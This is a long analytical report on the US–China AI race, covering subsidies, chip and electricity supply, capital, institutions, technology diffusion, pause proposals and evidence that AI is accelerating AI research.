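This defence is sound but incomplete, because waste also does strategic harm. Money that props up weak carmakers can't pay for basic research, on which China spends about half as much as the US. Foreign governments also retaliate with tariffs. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* estimates that these tariffs cancel about a quarter of the effect of China's subsidies on companies' sales growth. In its yearly review, *People's Republic of China* (2026), the IMF blames state-led investment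 and unwarranted industrial support for weakening productivity and increasing financial risks.

Waste does the most harm when it uses up something money can't replace. China can make up the money lost on a failed car plant, but it has few advanced AI chips. After ChatGPT's success, local governments rushed to build AI data centres, often in remote places and with incompatible chips. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. That figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, and demand has risen a lot since. But the same rush to build that left China with too many shipyards also scattered its limited supply of advanced chips.

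Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) find in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* that Beijing is extending state support to every stage of production, from raw materials and machinery to services and frontier technologies.

### Factories and power stations

China's manufacturing scale is an argument for its advantage even if the government spent its subsidies badly. Its share of the world's manufacturing value added (sales minus the cost of materials) rose from 25.9% in 2015 to 28.8% in 2023, about as much as the US, Germany and Japan combined. The West as a whole, including the rest of the EU, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, still accounts for roughly 45%, but no Western government can direct all of that production.

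Value added at market prices also understates China's physical output, because Chinese goods are cheap. China makes more than half of the world's steel by weight. In a war or a sudden shortage, the quantity of goods a country can make matters more than their market value.

Manufacturing at scale helps innovation when a technology improves through production. A Chinese robot maker can buy motors, batteries and sensors from suppliers that already make them by the million for electric cars, and it can get a new part in days. Frontier AI models gain little from this directly, but AI used in machines could gain a lot, since those machines need factories to build them and to use them.

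Electricity is the part of this scale most directly relevant to AI. China used about 10,400 terawatt-hours in 2025, two and a half times as much as the US. In 2000 it used little more than a third as much as the US. China's consumption grew by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly what Germany uses in a year, while US consumption grew by about 100.

American electricity demand had barely changed for 15 years before the data centre boom, so utilities were no longer building quickly. A new power plant typically starts up about five years after its developer applies to connect it to the grid. Buyers of large gas turbines also wait years for delivery. In the region around Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, the price that utilities pay to guarantee future supply rose more than tenfold in two years. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said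 the company had chips in storage because it lacked buildings with power to put them in.

A rough calculation shows how tight the American power supply is. An Nvidia chip draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so McGuire's estimate of 6.75 million chips in 2026 implies about 12 gigawatts of new demand. If the US takes 72% of them, its share of AI compute since 2022, it needs almost nine gigawatts. That is about four-fifths of the growth in American electricity consumption in 2025, which was equal to 11 gigawatts running all year.

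China is less clearly ahead in construction speed. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that an American AI data centre takes about three years from breaking ground, while China can build a hospital in a weekend. But in 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. American companies can build fast when they don't rely on the grid, though they pay more for power and often face opposition from neighbours.

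### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Some Chinese provinces are trying to give China the advantage by subsidising electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting these data centres' electricity bills by up to half, which lowered the price to about 5.6 American cents per kilowatt-hour.

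Suppose an Nvidia chip and its share of the equipment cost $40,000 and run for four years, or about 35,000 hours. At 1.8 kilowatts and an American price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $5,000. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so their electricity costs about $8,800 even at the subsidised Chinese price. China would need power at 3.2 cents a kilowatt-hour (8 ÷ 2.5) to match the American electricity cost.

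The $3,800 difference is less than a tenth of the price of the Nvidia hardware. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so China's cheaper power gives it little advantage over America. A Huawei system that did the same work and cost a tenth less upfront would make up for its electricity bill.

China has cheap power, but it lacks the chips to use it all. A Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C chips draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The million chips that Huawei may make in 2026 would therefore need 1.5 gigawatts. China's electricity consumption grows by that much every ten days. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have 280 gigawatts to spare by 2030, enough to run about 190 million such chips. At two million a year, McGuire's middle estimate for 2027, Huawei would take 95 years to make that many. Later chips will draw more power, but even if they drew three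 times as much, it would take Huawei over 30 years to make enough.

America's electricity shortage would have to be extreme to close the gap in computing power. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's 2027 output provides 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Nvidia's customers would have to leave 49 of every 50 new chips unplugged for Huawei to match Nvidia. Chips from other Chinese makers, legal imports and smuggling would lower that number somewhat, but the actual shortage is much milder, delaying data centres by months and pushing some abroad.

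Electricity could matter much more in the 2030s. If China gets its own EUV machines working and can make tens of millions of good chips a year, it will be able to power them all, while the US may not be able to power as many. Until then, China can't use its large advantage in power generation, and the US has time to fix its grid.

### The CHIPS Act and other Western subsidies

Western governments have taken up industrial policy again, mostly in response to China. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, funded research, and created a 25% tax credit on investment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 but kept the requirement that construction begin before the end of 2026.

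The clearest result is in Arizona, where TSMC, with a $6.6 billion grant, began mass production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. In October 2025 the plant made its first wafer of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest AI chips at the time. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging because the American packaging plants weren't ready. In 2024, American industry forecast that the US would have 28% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity by 2032, up from none in 2022.

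Intel won the largest award, almost $7.9 billion, but has been the disappointment among the recipients. It then put off the first of its new Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or later as it lost money and customers. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of the unpaid support into a government stake of about 10% in the company. Intel did start making chips in Arizona that autumn with its most advanced process.

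Europe has fared worse. In 2023 it set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the EU's auditors forecast in 2025 that it would reach 11.7%. Intel cancelled a German factory for which Berlin had promised almost €10 billion. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025 after raising about $15 billion, much of it in public loans and guarantees. Japan has done better. TSMC opened a subsidised factory at Kumamoto in February 2024, less than two years after construction began, though it makes older kinds of chip than TSMC's Arizona plant.

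The best Western projects apply a lesson from Chinese shipyards by paying efficient firms to invest instead of paying new ones to enter. The CHIPS Act could do this because the world's best chipmakers are Western firms that were willing to build in America if subsidized. It moved existing know-how to a safer place, which is much easier than acquiring it. China's Big Fund had to back SMIC because TSMC wasn't for sale, and this difference in which firms each government could fund explains more of the gap in results than the quality of their planning.

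## What are the West's institutional strengths, and are they holding?

When Congress decided to subsidise chip factories, it could pay the world's best chipmakers to build them, which Beijing could not do. One explanation is that countries with open institutions produce more inventive firms. If so, the West's lead depends on independent courts, private investors, free universities and willing allies. Governments can't create these with subsidies and can damage them fairly quickly.

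### Do open institutions produce more invention?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, distinguish two kinds of institutions in their 2012 book *Why Nations Fail*. Inclusive institutions protect everyone's property and let anyone start a business, while extractive ones serve a small elite. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that new technology ruins old businesses and brings "the destruction of the economic privileges and political power of certain people" (quoted in MIT News), so an elite that can block it has a reason to do so.

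An extractive country can still grow quickly while it is far behind, because its government can order people to build steelworks like those elsewhere, but it is harder to order them to invent something. In the catch-up model, such a country has a high c but its s stays below g, so it never draws level. The Christian Science Monitor article *Why Nations Fail* reported Acemoglu's prediction that China's income per person would level off at less than half of America's. It had reached about a third by 2025, so the prediction may come true. But a country can be much poorer than the US on average and still lead in particular technologies, as China does in batteries.

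Chenggang Xu, an economist at Stanford, attributes China's fast growth to how the Communist Party governed. In an essay based on his book *Institutional Genes*, he writes that the party, despite claiming to lead everything, left most administration to provinces and cities and kept control of strategy, ideology and senior appointments. Local officials won promotion by delivering growth, so they let private firms expand because those firms produced it. Beijing had not planned this expansion, though it wrote private property rights into the constitution in 2004. Xu argues that Xi Jinping has reversed much of the loosening since 2013.

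*Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) claims that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. This is too strong, since fewer than 5% of British people could vote in the 1780s and Germany led the world in chemicals under an emperor. The paper's better argument is that high American wages give firms a reason to automate, while Chinese firms face weak spending, falling prices and high unemployment. Yet China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, so weak demand hasn't stopped its factories from automating.

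Acemoglu conceded in the Taipei Times (2025) that DeepSeek's success seemed to challenge his theory, but argued that DeepSeek had combined methods pioneered in the US and that China had yet to show it could produce game-changing methods of its own. GRPO and Moonshot's work on Muon probably aren't game-changing, since both improve on American methods. He also pointed out that most Chinese AI firms, unlike DeepSeek, worked for the government or with its money. China's best AI developers are among those the state did least to create, which fits his theory better than their success does.

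### When the police are the customer

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from facial recognition, where Chinese firms are among the world's leaders. The software has to learn from huge numbers of faces, and the Chinese police have video of them. A firm that wins a police contract can train its algorithms on that video and then use them in products for shops.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's releases, which they sorted by intended customer using a neural network.

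The researchers compared only firms that had won police contracts, because better firms win more contracts and a contract also brings money and connections. Some of the firms had contracts in places with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person, which gave them access to more video. The two groups had released software at similar rates before their first contracts. Over the next three years, the firms with more video released about two more commercial products than the others. They also released more government software, so police work didn't crowd out their commercial work.

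Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether political repression itself funds innovation. They found that police bought more facial recognition software after local unrest. Because something else, such as a local boom, might cause both, they also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what software the police need. Where police already had more of the technology, weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

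Two years after winning a contract that followed unrest, firms had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

These studies show that a repressive state can stimulate innovation when it is a large customer and owns the data. They are less informative about how important the innovations are, because they count minor and major products equally. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions. Police video is of little use for training a language model, which learns mainly from text.

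### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they stopped his payments company, Ant, from holding what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores, days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.

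Dan Wang, who worked as a technology analyst in China, writes in *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an excerpt from his book *Breakneck*, that Xi erased a trillion dollars of company value in a few months. He thinks the leadership wanted to shift the country's effort from consumer apps to chips and aircraft, and that it took years to see how badly it had frightened entrepreneurs and investors.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, measures some of the damage from the competition guidelines for online platforms that China issued in February 2021. Regulators elsewhere often hope such rules will make room for start-ups. The paper compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and other giants had been active with 127 in which they had not, from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the first group fell by 22.7% relative to the second,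 with the largest drop in early-stage funding, and the number of new firms fell by 17.4%.

The word "relative" matters because investors could have moved money from one group to the other. If each group starts with 100 investments a month, and the exposed group falls to 85 while the other rises to 110, the exposed group ends up 22.7% below the other (85 ÷ 110 = 0.773), but the total falls by only 2.5%. Some investors probably did switch. The Japan Times (2022) reported that they were crowding into the fields Beijing favoured and joked about "PPT companies", start-ups with nothing but a PowerPoint presentation.

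The crackdown therefore steered money towards chips, as Beijing wanted, although much of it may have gone to bad companies. It doesn't seem to have crippled Chinese AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, and Alibaba became one of Moonshot's main investors. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with private entrepreneurs, which investors took as a sign that the campaign was over.

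But entrepreneurs can't be sure it won't start again. In 2026 Beijing vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded by Chinese engineers, citing its controls on technology exports. A founder who hopes to sell a company to a foreign buyer now has a reason to start it outside China.

### How large is the capital advantage?

American companies raise far more money for AI than Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on what you count. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, except the second row, which is a rough estimate based on the report's data.

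| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| The same, plus government money | About $288 billion | About $31 billion | 9 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 6 |

The ratio of 23 covers only private funding rounds and leaves out China's government investment funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. If they invested most of that over ten years, they spent about $18 billion a year, more than China's private investment in 2025. US government agencies spent $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or less than $2 billion a year. Adding these annual government figures to private investment reduces the ratio to about nine. The private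 figures may already include some of the Chinese government money, which would make the true ratio a little higher.

Funding rounds also leave out what established companies spend from their own resources. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures reported by Fortune. Not all of this is for AI, but the 2026 figure is more than the roughly $550 billion China spent on research and development in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders on AI, announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years.

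The West's advantages in capital and chips overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Most AI spending goes on data centres, and Chinese companies can't freely buy the chips to fill them. With better access to chips, they would probably spend more.

### What would a market fall do?

American AI spending depends on investor confidence, which has weakened. The main chip stock index lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026. Some companies have promised to spend money they don't yet earn. OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle that begins in 2027. That is $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in late November. Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses to fall back on, but Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

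If American spending halved for several years while China's held steady, America's advantage in computing power would eventually halve too. Under the formula that converts computing power into time, that would shorten its lead by about six months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 4.2). The effect would be gradual, since companies would keep running the chips they had already bought. But a crash would leave less behind than the dot-com crash did, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while the fibre-optic cables left by bankrupt telecoms firms were used for decades.

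Chinese government funds don't depend on rising share prices. In March 2025 Beijing announced a $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which is meant to run for 20 years. Long-term funding can be wasted, as the shipyards showed, but it would be an advantage during a long slump.

Private investors are supposed to make up for their impatience by backing many different ideas. Acemoglu doubts that they do so in AI. In the Taipei Times he accused American companies of groupthink because nearly all of them were betting on ever larger models. That approach has worked so far, but if it stopped working, most of the American industry would be in trouble at the same time.

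### A coalition larger than China

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, think the United States is too small to match China alone. In *Underestimating China* (2025), they call for "allied scale", which means pooling the economic, technological and military capacity of the US and its partners. Doshi argues in *Balancing a Bigger China* that among equally productive industrial countries, the larger tends to win. Britain's share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910 as the US and Germany outgrew it. China now has twice America's manufacturing capacity.

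Doshi's proposed coalition consists of the US, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. It has more than twice China's output after adjusting for prices, and about half of the world's manufacturing, compared with a third for China. India accounts for about a sixth of the coalition's output, but it isn't an American ally and has few of the technologies in which the West leads. Without India, the coalition's output is still about twice China's.

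Members of a Western alliance could contribute different things. Doshi suggests that Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders, who are two to three times as productive as American ones, help rebuild the US navy, and that Taiwanese firms build more chip factories in America. He also wants a shared tariff wall against subsidised Chinese goods and an "economic Article 5", under which members would respond together when Beijing put economic pressure on one of them. Even the United States could use such help, since China used its rare earths in 2025 to make Washington drop some trade measures.

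In a speech reported in Stanford SCCEI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026), Doshi admitted that the coalition's advantage was "entirely theoretical". Adding up the members' output makes sense only if they act together, but their interests differ. For example, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China, so tighter American controls on chipmaking tools threaten their existing investments as well as future sales.

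Washington has made cooperation with allies harder. In 2025 President Trump put tariffs on nearly all of them and threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. Japan and South Korea promised to invest at least $350 billion each in America in return for lower tariffs. That September, immigration officers arrested more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many were there to install equipment, work that requires tacit knowledge the US was trying to attract.

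Export rules have caused resentment too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips while capping sales to other countries, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Dutch and Japanese governments limited their own companies' sales to China in 2023, but two years later Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there.

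Doshi replies that the alliances survived the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq, and that allies still need American weapons and markets. Some evidence supports this. In December 2025 Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other countries joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. The West has also kept its hold on chipmaking, since ASML still can't sell EUV machines to China. The bigger danger is probably that allied firms and governments will gradually look for suppliers and customers that depend less on Washington.

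### Universities and the long run

Acemoglu also applies his theory to the United States. He regards Trump as a symptom of a decline that began years earlier, according to *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail' warns U.S. democracy won't survive* (Angelo, 2026). If inclusive institutions cause innovation, a country that weakens them should eventually innovate less.

Research funding was among the Trump administration's first targets. In 2025 the administration cancelled thousands of grants and asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, by 57%. It also froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research money after the university refused demands about its admissions and hiring. But Congress cut the foundation's budget by only about 3%, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled the Harvard freeze illegal. The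 government appealed.

Those checks are one of the West's institutional strengths, and they have mostly worked so far. But a laboratory that loses its funding for a year may have to lay off people it can't get back, even if it later wins in court. The European Union has set aside €500 million to attract researchers from abroad. Researchers who leave the United States for Europe remain in the West, but they no longer strengthen American universities.

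Cutting basic research today would have little effect on the current AI lead. Mixture of experts, the design that helped DeepSeek save computing power, comes from a 1991 paper by researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto, published 33 years before DeepSeek's V3. If basic research often takes that long to find practical use, the full effect of cutting it won't appear until the late 2050s, when China will also have far fewer young scientists.

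China limits academic freedom, and the Communist Party secretary of a public university outranks its president. Chinese researchers still publish more leading work in chemistry and the physical sciences than American researchers do. Political control does less harm in fields whose results don't threaten the party. It may be a bigger problem for recruiting foreign researchers, who can choose where to live.

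### Engineers and lawyers

Wang describes China as an "engineering state" that builds quickly and America as a "lawyerly society" whose elite excels at obstruction. All nine members of China's top leadership body in 2002 had trained as engineers. High-speed rail shows the contrast. In 2008 China began building a line from Beijing to Shanghai, which opened three years later. Also in 2008, Californians voted for a line from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and no train has run on it.

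Wang thinks engineers sometimes govern badly. He argues that they treat people as quantities and that their mistakes can affect a whole country, as with the one-child policy and the long Covid lockdowns. He would like China to give individuals more legal protection and America to recover its ability to build.

Critics say the contrast between China's engineers and America's lawyers is too neat. Made in China Journal's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, a review by Aoqi Wu, cites a count in which engineers' share of the Politburo fell from 70% in 2002 to 20% in 2017, then rose to 33% in 2022. If engineers in office explained China's building, it should have slowed when they left. Wu suggests that fast building belongs to a stage of development, since America also built its railways before it had many of the rules that now slow construction. He adds that Americans made similar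 comparisons with Japan in the 1970s, and that these looked much less convincing after Japan's long slump began in the early 1990s.

Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) calls Wang's contrast in *Breakneck* a "false dichotomy", because law is a crucial part of American capitalism. Investors put $286 billion into private AI companies in one year partly because they expected courts to enforce their contracts. Sisson's *How China Builds* (2026) notes that *Breakneck* mixes autobiography and travel writing with its argument, so the book illustrates the contrast more than it tests it.

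Wang's idea applies better to data centres and power lines than to AI models, because training a model doesn't require planning permission. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures, by CNBC's count. They objected to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution.

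The blocked projects are small compared with the hundreds of billions that companies spend each year, and a developer can usually try another county. Local opposition will matter more if it spreads to the places with spare electricity. It can also improve projects by making companies pay for the power lines they need. In China, where neighbours have less say, local governments built many data centres that then stood idle.

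### Calls for a pause

Some Americans want to stop the most advanced AI work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, which hasn't passed, to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

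Supporters argue that developers don't fully understand their models and can't reliably control them, and that a mistake with a much stronger system might be impossible to undo. They also think that competition gives each company a reason to test less than it should, and that being first to build something unsafe isn't an advantage.

The catch-up model gives a rough idea of what would happen if one side paused. In the fast field, the follower borrows at c = 2, makes its own progress at s = 0.5 and trails by 2.7 months, at 80% of the leader's level. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in just under four months. This takes longer than 2.7 months because the follower has less left to borrow as the gap closes. It then moves ahead through its own research.

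Many supporters therefore want an international agreement. If both sides stopped, the gap would stay as it was, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips in them are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

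## What is a lead of a few months worth?

What the West would lose by pausing AI development depends on how much its lead is worth, and so does the case for chip controls. American AI models are three to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If countries gain from a technology mainly by using it widely, those months are worth little. If AI is about to speed up its own development, they could be worth a great deal. In a war, the lead helps only if the leader's armed forces get its better models before the rival's forces get theirs.

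### Why users can overtake inventors

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in his Oxford doctoral thesis (2021), later the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that using new technologies widely matters more to a country's rise than inventing them. Ding thinks the most important technologies are general-purpose ones such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in nearly every industry and need many other inventions to go with them. A country gains little from such a technology until thousands of ordinary firms have learned to use it. He was arguing against the standard theory, in which a country rises by leading a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them.

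It can take decades to put a new technology to good use. Engineers built the first practical industrial dynamos in the 1870s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until around 1919. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine that turned one long shaft for the whole building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, so having dynamos six months before anyone else would have made almost no difference.

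Ding's best case is the period from 1870 to 1914, when Britain lost its economic lead. Germany led the most scientific industry of that period. By 1913 its firms made over 80% of the world's synthetic dyes, although the British chemist William Perkin had discovered the first successful one in 1856. Germany should have taken Britain's place by the standard theory, but its income per head in 1913 was still about a quarter lower than Britain's, while the United States, which was behind both in science, had overtaken Britain.

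Ding's explanation is machine tools. American manufacturers learned to cut metal parts so precisely that any part would fit any copy of the product, and makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars came to use the same kinds of machine. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German industry. This was possible because American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and engineers agreed on standard sizes for things like screws.

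He tells a similar story about Japan, which dominated memory chips and much of consumer electronics in the late 1980s. Japanese firms outside electronics were slower than American ones to adopt computers, partly because Japan's universities trained fewer software engineers. Japan's output per hour never got much above 70% of America's.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares Ding's version of the race to a marathon and the standard version to a sprint. A head start of a few seconds often decides a sprint but rarely a marathon.

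Ding's theory rests on a few cases, and each has other explanations. America's large market and cheap raw materials would explain much of its rise even if its engineers had been no better than its rivals'. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls it "an apolitical theory" in a set of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Politics did matter in these cases, since Washington pressed Japan into the chip agreement of 1986. The theory is also about economic growth over decades, so a short lead could still matter in a war.

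### Who uses AI more?

Ding doubts that China is good at spreading technology. In a 2023 article, he averaged China's rankings in a global index and found it about 14th in the world for creating new technology but about 47th for putting it to use. More recent figures are mixed. Several of those below come from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China.

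| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% | Microsoft, in Luong |
| Monthly visits to the most popular chatbot, December 2025 | 451 million (DeepSeek) | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) | AICPB, in Luong |
| New industrial robots, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | International Federation of Robotics |
| New robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers | About 3.4 | About 3.0 | Calculated from the row above |

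Microsoft ranks the United States well ahead of China in AI use, but only 24th in the world. The top two countries, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, have never led in frontier models, which is what Ding's theory would predict. Microsoft's figure for China is its least reliable, because its coverage there is less robust. A Chinese government body, the China Internet Network Information Center, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. If that is right, China was already ahead of the United States.

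China and the US each added about three robots for every thousand manufacturing workers, since China has more than 100 million such workers and the US has fewer than 13 million. Robots also don't necessarily use AI, and most of those that weld car bodies repeat a fixed programme.

Outside China, Chinese models are much more popular with developers than with the public. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. By the end of the year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, Luong reports, and Airbnb was using Qwen for customer service. But American chatbots received 93% of the world's visits to leading chatbot websites in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate that Luong cites.

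The download figures exaggerate how much Chinese models are used. The count of derived models includes compressed copies and merged versions as well as newly trained ones. Luong also quotes a venture capitalist's rough guess that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The Economist had reported that guess as applying only to start-ups that use open models, which are a minority.

Luong argues that China's strategy works through two feedback loops. In the first, developers adapt open models and publish the results, which others then improve. In the second, factories use these models, collect data on how the models perform, and train better ones. Much of this work needs only small models, which Nvidia researchers estimate cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier models. American export controls therefore do little to slow the second loop.

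The first loop clearly exists, but it is open to everyone. An American company that adapts Qwen gains as much from it as a Chinese one, and can switch to another model next year. China gets influence over technical standards and over what some models will discuss.

There is much less evidence for the second loop. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year, but this doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered". The loop would be real if Chinese robots and inspection systems began improving faster than foreign ones that run on equally good models.

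Ding's answer is right for AI if older, cheaper models can do most of the valuable work. Prices give it some support. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost a quarter as much, $1.20 per million tokens against $4.81. Revenue is evidence against it, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses are paying a great deal for something Chinese models don't offer, though that may be partly trust rather than ability.

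### When AI speeds up AI research

In Ding's cases, such as the dynamo, the technology did not help people invent its next version. An AI model can, by writing the code and running the experiments for its successor. If the better model makes research faster, the leader gets the next model sooner, and that one makes research faster still.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development concerns a single company. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

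Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company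 would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The group's dates depend on what it extrapolates. Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028, while the group's main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The group couldn't establish why its earlier model had been wrong, so the new dates could be too early or too late. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

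### Does faster research lengthen the lead?

Anthropic thinks it can. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI researchers will strengthen this effect. If the US stops smuggling, offshore computing and distillation, Anthropic thinks it may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If it doesn't, Chinese models will be only a few months behind. (These policies would also restrict Anthropic's competitors.)

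The catch-up model can test the claim. It uses the frontier's growth rate (g), the follower's borrowing rate (c) and the follower's own progress (s). The first row shows the illustrative fast field from earlier, and the other rows double g.

| g | c | s | Follower's level | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 2.4 months |
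| 2 | 0.235 | 0.5 | 14% | 12 months |

If the frontier moved twice as fast, the lead in months would hardly change, and it would shrink if the follower's own research sped up as much. But the follower's level would fall from 80% of the leader's to between 57% and 67%, so each month of the lead would be worth more. To get a 12-month lead, the leader would have to cut the follower's borrowing by 88%, or by 84% even if the follower's own research stopped completely. Closing the loopholes on Anthropic's list would have to achieve nearly all of that cut, while papers, open models and people who change jobs kept spreading methods.

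The result changes if followers learn more slowly as they fall further behind. In the version of the model where c = 3r (r is the follower's level relative to the leader's) and the follower does no research of its own, the lead is 4.9 months when g = 1 and 6.6 months when g = 2. When g = 3, the follower can no longer keep up and the lead grows without limit. A short lead could then become decisive. If this were happening, Chinese developers would take longer to reproduce each new American method, or Chinese models would fall further behind each time progress at the frontier speeds up. The lags measured so far show neither pattern, but most predate the speed-up.

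### Chips, theft and the cost of haste

One objection is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same kind of formula as the earlier comparison of people and compute, with labour counting for slightly more:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

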